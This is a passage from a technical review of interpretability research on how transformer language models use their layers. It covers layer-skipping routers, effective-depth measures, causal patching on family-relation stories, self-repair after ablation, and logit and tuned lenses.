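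That predictor improved accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from 17.7% to 46.1% on the easiest maths questions. Westerhoff and colleagues traced gains of this kind to the chosen paths leading the models to write answers in a format the scoring program could read. A single fixed path, used for every question, did this better than the router. When they changed the prompt so that the models used the right format anyway, the router's first choice was the normal path on all six models.

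Štefánik and colleagues also tested trained routers on seven models, using MMLU questions that the models answered by writing out the text of the chosen option. The normal path averaged 66.0%, as did the predictor from the 2026 follow-up. The routers from *Dr.LLM* scored 62.3%, and MindSkip, which skips only attention parts, scored 44.5%. Some of these routers had less training than the originals.

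Other results are more favourable. *SkipGPT* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained separate routers for the attention and the MLP of every layer, and each router decides for each token whether to skip it. With the Llama models' weights frozen, this skipped 25% of the computation and kept over 90% of the original performance. The accuracy tests offer a fixed set of answers, and shortened models generally score best on tests of that kind. *MACRO* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) learned one route through the layers for each task instead of one for each input, and reports beating *Dr.LLM* by 7.2%. Its routes allow an extra operation, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that the gains come from choosing separately for every input.

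### Ten runs that agree, and a shallower model

Trained routers might still show which layers a model can do without, if separate training runs kept arriving at the same ones. Sikdar (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 24 layers, training a router for each layer together with small adjustments to the model's weights. *LayerRoute* reports that in all ten runs, each with a different random seed, the routers marked the same nine layers, 8 to 16, as skippable.

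The runs agree mostly because they started with the same pattern of skipped layers and hardly moved from it. Each router computes a gate value between 0 and 1 and skips its layer if the value is 0.5 or less. Sikdar started the routers of layers 8 to 16 at about 0.269, so that they would skip from the first step, and all the others at about 0.731. After training, the two groups averaged 0.273 and 0.727. Testing whether training favours skipping the middle layers would require starting some runs with a different block of layers set to skip.

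The model did not usually skip the nine "skippable" layers. The average speedup was only 1.04 times, although skipping all nine would have removed more than a third of the layers. In one run, the routers would have skipped these layers if they had ignored the input. Sikdar found that the input reversed that decision for a median of 93% of the texts, so the layers mostly ran. The decisions depend on the text, but Sikdar could not establish what they respond to.

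The model predicted text better with skipping than with all layers running. Both measurements used the weights Sikdar trained alongside the routers, so the weights had not been trained to run with all layers. The result therefore doesn't show that the original Qwen model has harmful middle layers.

Any method that saves layers should also be compared with a model that has fewer of them. Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, made this comparison with models trained from scratch. Their 12-layer model had gates that could skip a block of layers in the middle of the network for each token. The gates were meant to skip more layers for easy tokens than for hard ones. They also trained ordinary models with 2 to 12 layers on the same web text.

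The gated model predicted text no better than an ordinary shallower model that used the same amount of computation, so choosing layers for each token brought no measured benefit. This held even though Lawson and Aitchison counted the full theoretical saving from every skipped layer. When they didn't push the gates to close, the gates stayed open and the model used nearly all its layers. The models were small, though, and other tokens could not attend to a token in the layers it skipped, which may have reduced accuracy.

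### A short path and the path the model takes

If a search finds a path of 22 layers that answers a question correctly, and the result holds under every control, then those 22 layers are enough for that question. It doesn't follow that the model was using only those 22 when it ran all 32.

The toy model that answers "Paris" shows why. Layers 1 and 3 are enough for that answer, and so are layer 1 and the backup, layer 4. A search that rewards right answers and short paths would score both pairs the same. If it returned layers 1 and 4, it would have left out layer 3, which the model uses in a normal run, and kept layer 4, which normally adds nothing.

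When a path chosen for an input corrects the full model's error, its computation must differ from the full model's, because the two give different answers.

A failed path is also hard to interpret. Štefánik and colleagues compared 419 pairs of paths on maths problems. In each pair, one path gave the right answer and the other gave a wrong one, but both had the same number of layer runs and repeats. In 69% of the pairs, the wrong path's final state pointed further from the usual directions of final states than the right path's did. Some short paths may therefore fail because the remaining layers can't process the state they receive, even if the skipped layers computed nothing necessary for the answer.

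## Do harder inputs or instruction tuning change which layers are used?

An ordinary model runs every layer on every token, but the layers an answer depends on could still vary with the question. A calculation step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer or at a later token. A model that must answer in a single token can't leave steps for later tokens, so a longer chain of dependent steps should extend into later layers.

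The growth could be slow, though. A model could combine a chain of eight family relations in pairs rather than work through them one at a time. That leaves four relations, then two, then one, so it takes three rounds. Doubling the chain would add only one more round, which a measurement accurate to within a few layers could miss.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues looked for deeper computation on two sets of questions. MATH contains competition problems sorted into difficulty levels, and MQuAKE contains questions that require a known number of linked facts, or hops. They reused their earlier measure of how much skipping a layer affects later tokens, averaged it over the layers above to get an importance $e_l$ for each layer $l$, and combined the importances into a depth score:

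$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l\,e_l}{\sum_{m} e_m}$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If a harder problem raised only the last layer's importance, from 1 to 3, the score would rise to 2.33.

The depth score did not rise with difficulty in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, based on 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of hops. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these models use a fixed amount of depth for every problem.

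The score can miss some kinds of adaptation. If a harder problem doubled every layer's importance, from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 8, 6, 4 and 2, the score would still be 2. The score also counts only effects on later tokens. If a model combined two facts in its upper layers and used the result only to predict the next token, the score would not count that work. Late layers do mostly this kind of work, so the score leaves out much of what they contribute.

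A second test partly fills this gap. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state after a given layer with an average state, which removes the information specific to that token, and checked whether the answer changed. Repeating this at every layer shows how far into the network the token still affects the answer. If a model worked through a sum from left to right, the last number should affect the answer until a later layer than the first number does. In a basic arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens affected the answer until about the middle of the network, and the later numbers did not keep their effect for more layers than the earlier ones. The result for a two-hop question was less clear. These individual examples show that a model can solve a problem without working through it layer by layer, but not how often this happens.

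### Three benchmarks of increasing difficulty

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, which they treat as increasingly difficult. They included base models, which have had no instruction tuning, instruction-tuned models, and models that DeepSeek had further trained on long chains of reasoning written by its R1 model. They measured effective depth with the criteria compared in the section on thresholds. The table gives two of them for the larger models, as a percentage of each model's depth:

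| Model | Cosine: HellaSwag | Cosine: GSM8K | Cosine: AIME24 | Divergence: HellaSwag | Divergence: GSM8K | Divergence: AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, base | 58 | 65 | 65 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 58 | 69 | 65 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| 14B, R1-distilled | 56 | 65 | 65 | 85 | 83 | 88 |
| 32B, base | 69 | 73 | 73 | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 69 | 73 | 69 | 95 | 92 | 92 |
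| 32B, R1-distilled | 67 | 67 | 73 | 92 | 88 | 91 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays largely the same as tasks get harder, but their results give slight reason to doubt this. By the cosine criterion, the turn comes later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models they tested, at the same layer in five, and earlier in none. In the 14B models, the difference is three or four layers out of 48.

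Difficulty probably doesn't explain the small shift between HellaSwag and the maths benchmarks, which may simply reflect the different kinds of text. GSM8K and AIME24 are a cleaner test of difficulty because both consist of maths problems and AIME24 is far harder. Three models turn later on AIME24 than on GSM8K, five show no change, and four turn earlier. Those four are all the instruction-tuned models.

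### How an effect could stay hidden

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both studies may have missed a real effect because they averaged over many tokens and controlled difficulty too loosely.

Averaging over tokens can hide a large change in a few of them. If five tokens in a 200-token solution need ten more layers when the problem is hard, the average rises by only a quarter of a layer. Hu and colleagues averaged their measures over the answer, so they could have missed such a change. The depth score is less affected because it uses the largest effect over tokens, although a single sensitive token in an easy problem can leave that maximum little room to rise.

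How hard a question is for a person is also a poor guide to how many layers a model needs for one token. A hard competition problem may need more steps, not harder ones, and a model that writes out its working can take each step at a new token. A multi-hop question may not need more layers either, because the model may have memorised the final answer instead of combining the facts.

### Family stories with one-word answers

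Curth and colleagues designed a task that avoids these problems. Each story describes a chain of two to ten family relations. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The story stops just before the answer, which is always a single token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps. They tested models ranging from small versions of GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with 100 stories for each chain length.

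They first applied the logit lens at the last token. In every model, family words became very probable about two-thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In four larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

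The models also reach higher accuracy on short chains, which makes it harder to tell whether they process those stories in earlier layers. Suppose accuracy ends at 80% on short-chain stories and 20% on long-chain ones, and at each layer both have reached the same fraction of their final accuracy. Accuracy on the short-chain stories will pass 10% at an earlier layer, even though the model doesn't process them any earlier. Comparing only stories that the model answers correctly at its final layer would remove this problem.

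The second method, causal patching, tracks where the information is. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a story and save all its states.
2. Change one relation in the story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one token's state at one layer with the saved state from the first run.
4. Measure how far the original answer returns.

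Write $D$ for the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. The recovery score is

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right).$$

If $D$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

Patching the changed word works in early layers, before its information has spread to other tokens, while patching the last token works in late layers, after the information has reached it. The model moves and combines the relations in the layers in between.

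In longer stories, information generally began to leave the changed word at an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues take this as evidence that models use more layers to combine longer chains. But in their main test, information also began to reach the last token earlier, so part of the change may be the whole process shifting to earlier layers. In a second test with more varied relations, information began to leave the changed word earlier but did not begin to reach the last token earlier, which fits their explanation better.

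The main patching test is also a weak test of difficulty, because the original stories contained only brothers and sisters. A brother's brother is usually another brother, so a long chain of siblings needs little more reasoning than a short one. In all the stories, longer chains also mean longer texts. Adding irrelevant sentences to a two-hop story would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

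The prompt format may matter too. Curth and colleagues gave the stories to instruction-tuned models without the chat format those models were trained on. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first on up to half of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers, but on only about 10% at the final layer, where it often predicted a blank to fill in.

### The choice of measure

Curth and colleagues also used measures from the earlier studies on their own stories, recording the relative size of each layer's update and its cosine similarity to the state. In models not trained on the task, the differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent across model families.

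This result complicates their explanation of the disagreement. The stories had controlled difficulty, and one of the measurements used the last token alone, yet no clear effect appeared. Measured by update size, contributions were slightly larger on long chains when averaged over all the prompt tokens but not at the last token, the opposite of what the averaging objection predicts. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what each study measures. An update can have the same size and a similar angle to the state whether it carries the relation "uncle" or "brother", but patching can distinguish them.

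The evidence favours some adaptation in larger models on this task, but the effect is modest and was found in one artificial kind of story. It doesn't show that models use more of their layers on hard problems in general.

### Training can make depth use adaptive

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, with the loss computed only on the answer. They compared full finetuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which learns small adjustments to selected weights, here the attention weights.

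The models learned the task with both full finetuning and LoRA. In both cases, patching showed that the models started combining relations in earlier layers and finished in later layers when chains were longer. The logit lens showed that, with full finetuning, the right answer emerged in later layers for longer chains, especially in larger models, while with LoRA it emerged at about the same layer for every chain length.

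Every fully finetuned model lost its general ability to predict text, with a perplexity above 1,000 on Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 14.2 before training and 14.5 after LoRA training. The LoRA models also handled chains of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in their training, while the fully finetuned models did worse on them. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to spread ten steps over all its layers has no layers left for additional steps.

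Csordás and colleagues found much less change when they finetuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. Their summary measure suggested deeper computation, but in individual examples only the last one or two tokens before the prediction were affected. Curth and colleagues, by contrast, used smaller models, a learning rate ten times as high, and a task with one-token answers.

Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps, judging from four examples. The effect on answers was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer, not the question. A question's next word is often hard to guess, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that modelling this uncertainty takes up capacity that could otherwise go to the answer. So the transformer architecture doesn't rule out adaptive depth, but ordinary pretraining may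 do little to encourage it, since the same layers have to handle every kind of text.

### Layer counts for individual tokens

Trained routers give much more detail because they produce a layer count for every token. In *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) added routers to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without changing the model's own weights, a method they call FlexiDepth. The routers can skip only the last 16 of the 32 layers, so every token uses at least 16.

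At each of these layers, a small network computes a gate value between 0 and 1 from the token's normalised state. If the gate value exceeds a threshold, the token goes through the layer. Otherwise it skips the attention calculation and goes through an adapter, a trained MLP with one-sixteenth of the usual inner width. The model still computes a key and value for the skipped token, so later tokens can attend to it.

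Training balances the usual prediction loss against a penalty for using layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{l} g_{t,l}\right)^2$$

Here $g_{t,l}$ is the gate value for token $t$ at layer $l$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the squaring, each further layer adds more to the penalty than the one before. If every open gate has a value of 1, the eleventh adds 21 to a token's penalty and the sixteenth adds 31.

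Luo and colleagues then gave the model 100 news paragraphs and 100 lists of numbers, with several instructions for each:

| Task | Average layers per generated token |
|---|---|
| Repeat a list of numbers | 20.09 |
| Copy a paragraph | 21.95 |
| Add the numbers | 22.45 |
| Multiply the numbers | 23.90 |
| Summarise a paragraph in one sentence | 28.65 |
| Continue a paragraph | 30.27 |

Within an answer, the number of layers used varies in a way that seems sensible. When the model adds a list of numbers, it uses more layers for the result of each sum than for the numbers it copies to the left of the equals sign. It uses few layers to finish a name it has already begun.

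The number of layers used follows predictability more closely than difficulty. Multiplying a list of two-digit numbers is much harder for the model than continuing a news story, but the model uses over six fewer layers per token to do it. Many of the tokens in a multiplication are copied digits and symbols, whereas a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Likewise, with the penalty fixed, the model uses about 30 layers on HellaSwag and 21.6 on GSM8K, although GSM8K is supposed to require more reasoning.

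Using more layers also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In one multiplication example, the model uses all 32 layers for the results and still gives 945 × 43 as 40,515 instead of 40,635.

### Does the router reveal a need?

It is tempting to treat these counts as measurements of how much computation Llama needed for each token. But they depend heavily on the penalty. Luo and colleagues trained versions with three different weights:

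| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Layers skipped on GSM8K | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 67.9 |
| 0.0005 | 3.49 | 68.7 |
| 0.001 | 10.42 | 65.7 |
| 0.002 | 12.53 | 52.8 |

Doubling the weight from 0.0005 to 0.001 triples the number of skipped layers and lowers the score by three points. The count of 21.6 layers for GSM8K therefore applies only to the trained system at one setting of this weight.

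When Luo and colleagues trained FlexiDepth without its adapters, the model kept only 28.1% of its benchmark performance. Tokens that "skip" a layer therefore still receive computation that the model depends on. The original Llama had no adapters, so the layer counts can't show that it could have done without those layers. A simpler router also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 65.7% to 13.1%, and Luo and colleagues found that it gave too few layers to tokens that required calculation.

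Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) give further reasons for caution in *AVERT*. Their routers receive a budget with each request, such as running 60% of the layers on average, and can distribute it unevenly across tokens. At that budget, Llama-3.1-8B used between 2 and 31 layers per token in one response. When they trained the same system on the prediction loss alone, without a penalty for missing the budget, it ran at least 99.6% of the layers at every budget tested.

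The layers chosen at different budgets don't form a consistent ranking either. At the same position in the same text, a router sometimes runs a layer under a low budget and skips it under a higher one. This is probably because each skip changes the states that later routers receive, so a layer's usefulness depends on which others have run.

A router can also meet its target by skipping layers the answer depends on. With a target of 40%, Zheng and colleagues' model scored 2.0% on GSM8K, compared with 42.5% at a target of 100%.

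Still, the router's choices aren't arbitrary. At a fixed budget, tokens followed by a less certain prediction received more layers on average. Zheng and colleagues measured that uncertainty with all layers running, so it isn't just a result of skipping. At each decision, they also measured how much replacing the layer with an adapter changed the generated token's rank under the logit lens. The rank changed less where the router had chosen to skip. We can therefore learn something from a router about which tokens are relatively easy to process, even if its layer counts have no absolute meaning.

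A direct test would use the original model, without adapters or other trained additions. For tokens that the router sends through few layers, researchers could skip the layers it omits and measure the damage. They could then skip the same layers for tokens that it sends through many. If the damage were much smaller for the first group, the router's choices would reflect a difference between tokens that existed before it was trained.

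### The same critical layers after tuning

Instruction tuning could also change which layers a model uses, since it changes weights throughout the network. In the most direct comparison, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed each layer in turn from four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested each version on 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 MATH problems and 1,000 trivia questions.

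The same layers were critical before and after further training. In Qwen, removing layer 23 reduced maths accuracy the most, apart from removing a layer near the very start. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered maths accuracy by 60% to 80%, whereas the largest losses on trivia were 10% to 30%. The critical layers were also the same at all five difficulty levels of MATH, so this experiment provides no evidence that harder problems depend on different layers.

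These results support the claim that tuning keeps the main pattern of layer importance, but they don't show that layer 23 is specialised for mathematical reasoning. In the pruning experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also had trouble closing brackets in code without layer 23. In an example from Nepal and colleagues, Qwen without this layer correctly works out that someone reads 0.4 pages per minute and sets up the right division, 120/0.4, but gets 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 makes a similar mistake, calculating 20/8 as 4. These layers may matter more for exact calculation than for planning a solution.

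Answer length may partly explain the contrast with trivia. One wrong number can ruin a maths solution, while the trivia test accepted a response if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. But length can't explain why particular layers are critical, or why those layers stay the same across four kinds of training.

Layers that share a label such as "critical" can also perform quite different computations. At Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP caused nearly all the damage, and removing attention caused little. At Qwen's layer 23, both parts contributed.

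### Other comparisons of base and tuned models

Effective depth is similarly stable. Hu and colleagues tested directly comparable base and instruction-tuned models at 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size, the two versions' effective depths differ by at most three layers across three benchmarks and three criteria. The smaller models are less useful for this comparison because their "base" versions had extra maths training that the instruction-tuned versions did not.

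Training on long chains of reasoning didn't increase effective depth either. In the same 14B and 32B comparisons, the R1-distilled model's turning point never came later than its base model's, and sometimes came up to four layers earlier. Hu and colleagues attribute the distilled models' better reasoning to their use of more tokens, not to deeper computation per token.

Csordás and colleagues found that instruction tuning somewhat increased every layer's effect on later predictions in Llama 3.1 70B, but the late layers still had much less effect than the early ones.

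Early-exit results suggest that instruction tuning changes layer use somewhat. Wei and colleagues report that post-training, which includes instruction tuning, tends to lower their adaptability score, so the intermediate outputs resemble the final one less. The paths that Li and colleagues found by search also skip the middle layers less selectively in tuned models, but this is weak evidence because the search can succeed by luck.

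These findings are compatible, because tuning may change the depth at which an answer becomes readable through the output head without changing which layers the answer depends on. The family-story experiments show that one can change without the other. LoRA and full finetuning taught the models the same task, but LoRA left the depth at which family words became readable almost unchanged, while full finetuning moved it much earlier.

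## What do usage patterns show about the computation inside the model?

Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B ruins its arithmetic both before and after instruction tuning, while removing most other layers does much less harm. Both results could depend on how later layers respond to the skip. They may be unable to process the state that skipping layer 23 leaves them, so the failure doesn't show that layer 23 does the arithmetic. Later layers can also make up for a missing one, so the smaller harm from removing other layers doesn't show that those layers do very little.

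### Two layers that cover for each other

Suppose that without layers A and B, a model scores a wrong answer one point above the right one, and that each of these layers can add two points to the right answer's score. The table shows the right answer's lead in two versions of this model. In one version, both layers always add their points. In the other, B adds its points only when A doesn't.

| Layers that run | Both always add | B adds only without A |
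|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 |

In both versions, the model still gives the right answer if either layer is removed, but not if both are, as with layers 3 and 4 of the earlier toy model. A test that removes one layer at a time would therefore count both as unused. The test is most misleading about layer A in the last column, because A alone produces the answer in a normal run, yet removing it doesn't reduce the lead.

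Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Each attention part has several heads that work side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. When the text is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three of these heads help to write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads had raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the three main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57, so the backups' response was preserving the answer.

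Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can have the same activations in the intact model as an irrelevant component, and that removing either one alone changes nothing. They differ only once the main component is removed. So a halting rule based on activations from a normal run can't distinguish them, and neither can a test that removes one component at a time.

Their solution is to first remove the main components, which must be known in advance, and then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining one grows. On the "Mary" task, this ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. If the main components aren't known, a researcher could test every pair of layers, but this takes 496 runs per question in a 32-layer model and still misses backups that involve three layers.

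### How much do later layers restore?

When McGrath and colleagues replaced an attention part's output at middle depths on 1,209 factual prompts, changes in later parts restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a part that normally adds 2 points to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

A later attention part restored some of the points by increasing its contribution. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score restored the rest by lowering it less. The MLPs accounted for more of the response as depth increased, and for almost all of it by layer 23 of 32. At that layer, a straight-line fit between a part's original contribution and the later response explained 92% of the variation. The model's developers didn't use dropout, which switches off random parts during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the result.

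Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even improved the prediction. There is therefore no fixed factor by which a researcher could correct the results of removal tests.

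Some self-repair is just arithmetic. The output head divides the final state by its length before computing the logits, and removing an attention head usually shortens that state. Dividing by a smaller number then raises everything that the other components contributed. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after removal, and no later component responds, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

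Suppose a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to that logit, and the ratio is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution appears to have been replaced, although no other component did anything different. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough.

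### Backup or weakened opposition?

Late MLPs can appear to compensate for a removed component without any mechanism that detects the removal. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first one added. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the definition above, this is 70% self-repair, even though the first component's net contribution was only $0.3x$ to begin with.

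When removing a component does little damage, a backup may have taken over its work, in which case the damage understates what the component did in the normal run. Alternatively, a second component may have been opposing the first and stopped once it was removed, which would mean the damage correctly measures the first component's net effect. Removing both components distinguishes the two cases, because it does additional harm only if the second was acting as a backup.

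Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that weakened opposition explains most apparent self-repair. They asked four instruction-tuned models to judge short factual statements true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came one each from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons (individual MLP units) carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict.

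Instead of only deleting that signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A backup with a switch would stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough, and then jump. But for 68 of the 81 later components they examined, the contribution $E$ to the verdict followed roughly a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

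For 52 of those 68, $\gamma$ was negative, which means that a stronger signal increased their effect against the verdict. They had this effect in the intact model too, so removing the signal reduced an effect that was already there.

However, the straight line doesn't rule out backups. A component with own = 2 and $\gamma$ = −2 contributes nothing when the signal is at normal strength and two points when it is absent, like layer B in the last column of the table. Removing both components is therefore still the more informative test. The experiment also covers only one task with a one-token answer, and the researchers selected components whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, so the mix of causes seems to depend on the task or the components.

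A whole layer's update can also point partly against the update of the layer just before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that this is typical in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and also appears in instruction-tuned models. When the researchers removed one layer's update from the next layer's input, the next layer's update no longer pointed against it and, especially early in the network, began to point in a similar direction.

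Suppose layer 10 adds 10 units in some direction and layer 11 removes 4 of them, leaving 6. Skipping layer 10 lowers the total by 6 units rather than 10, because layer 11 then has nothing to remove. Skipping layer 11 leaves 4 extra units in the state. If the answer changes, those extra units may be the cause, and layer 11 may have supplied no new information.

### Harm from unfamiliar states

Later layers were trained on sums that included every earlier layer's update. Skipping a layer removes its update from the sum, and later layers may process the result badly even if the missing update carried no information about the question.

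The enormous values in a few tokens' states are an extreme example. Llama-2-7B has at most four of them in a text, and they first appear after layer 2, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set these values to zero at that point, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the values to their averages over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore needs these values, but they don't have to vary with the text. The zeroing experiment alone could easily have suggested that they held important information about each question.

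Comparing a skip with other replacements can separate the two kinds of harm. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines several, including these four:

| Replacement for the update | What the model loses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in a skip | The whole update | Later layers may get very unfamiliar input |
| Average over many texts | Only what varies with the text | The average may resemble no real update |
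| Update from another prompt | What was specific to this prompt | It brings in information from the other prompt |
| Fitted constant that does the least harm | Only what varies with the text | It requires an optimisation for each component |

Suppose one number in a layer's update is 6 when the right answer is "yes" and 4 when it is "no", and a later layer chooses "yes" if the number is above 5. Replacing the number with its average, 5, removes the information. Replacing it with its value from a random prompt gives 6 or 4, so the model is right about half the time and otherwise gets a clear but false signal. Setting it to zero always produces "no" and gives the later layer a value far outside the usual range.

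The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows how drastic the zero is. A replacement value $v$ has the signal strength

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two normal values and $\Delta$ is the opposite case's value minus this case's value. For a "yes" question, $m$ is 5 and $\Delta$ is −2, so setting the number to zero gives a strength of −5. Instead of removing the signal, this reverses it and makes it five times as strong. For a "no" question, the same zero makes the correct signal five times as strong. In the four instruction-tuned models, the strength that a zero produced also differed from one pair of statements to the next.

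One way to test what a layer contributes is to compare skipping it with replacing its update by its average update. If skipping hurts the model's performance but the average does not, later layers depend on something in the update that is the same for every text. If the average hurts performance too, the layer probably supplies information specific to the input. Layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B would be a good candidate for this comparison. The first token should have its own average, because its values are extremely large and averaging over all tokens would obscure them.

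If a model still answers correctly with eight layers skipped, the remaining layers can evidently work with the states they receive. When a skip does harm, the cause may be that later layers receive unfamiliar states. This disruption makes the skipped layer look more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important. The disruption can be large. In Johnston and Smith's experiment on long prompts, fitted linear maps recovered most of the retrieval that Qwen3-8B had lost, without running the skipped layers.

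### A readable answer doesn't make later layers idle

Reading a model's intermediate states doesn't disrupt its computation. But the logit lens, which applies the output head to those states, works only where they are already in the form the output head uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

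The tuned lens adds a translation step. For each layer $l$, researchers fit a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ so that applying the output head to

$$A_l h_l + b_l$$

gives probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this reveals meaningful predictions well before layer 21. Its predictions generally have lower perplexity than the logit lens's and are closer to the final output.

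But a successful translation doesn't show that the model could stop at that layer. Suppose the state after layer 20 stores the answer in its third number, with 1 for "Paris" and −1 for "Rome", but the output head uses only the first two numbers. Layer 21 copies the third number to the first. If the third number is 1, the logit lens shows a tie at layer 20, while the tuned lens shows "Paris" because its matrix has learned to do the same copying as layer 21. Without layer 21, though, the model can't output "Paris".

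A fitted lens can also pick up information that the model doesn't use, because it is trained only to match the model's final output. The tuned lens paper partly addresses this concern by showing that the features that most influence the lens also influence the model.

When even the plain logit lens ranks the right token first at layer 20, the later layers are plausibly unnecessary for choosing that token. If it stays first through every later layer and the program always picks the top token, stopping at layer 20 gives the same result. Stopping early can change the result if the program samples from the probabilities instead. For example, if the token's probability rises from 55% at layer 20 to 97% at the final layer, the program would pick a different token 45% of the time after an early stop, compared with 3% after a full run. Predicting later tokens may also require the keys and values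 that the skipped layers would have computed at this position.

The findings of Patrawala and colleagues are another reason for caution about intermediate readouts. If layer 21 normally removes part of what layer 20 adds, some of what a lens finds after layer 20 will be gone after layer 21. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context.

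### Separating attention from the MLP

Skipping a layer shows only the combined effect of its components. If one head adds two points to an answer's score and another head in the same layer subtracts two, skipping the layer leaves the score unchanged even though both heads were active. In the true-or-false experiment, a single neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct accounted for about half of the verdict, which shows how concentrated the important computation can be.

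Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) studied the attention and MLP updates within layers separately in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, they suppressed either all attention updates or all MLP updates from a chosen layer onward, then checked the new rank of the token the intact model ranked first. Suppressing MLP updates from an early layer onward worsened that token's rank by several orders of magnitude, and the effect shrank gradually as suppression started later. Suppressing attention updates changed the rank comparatively little.

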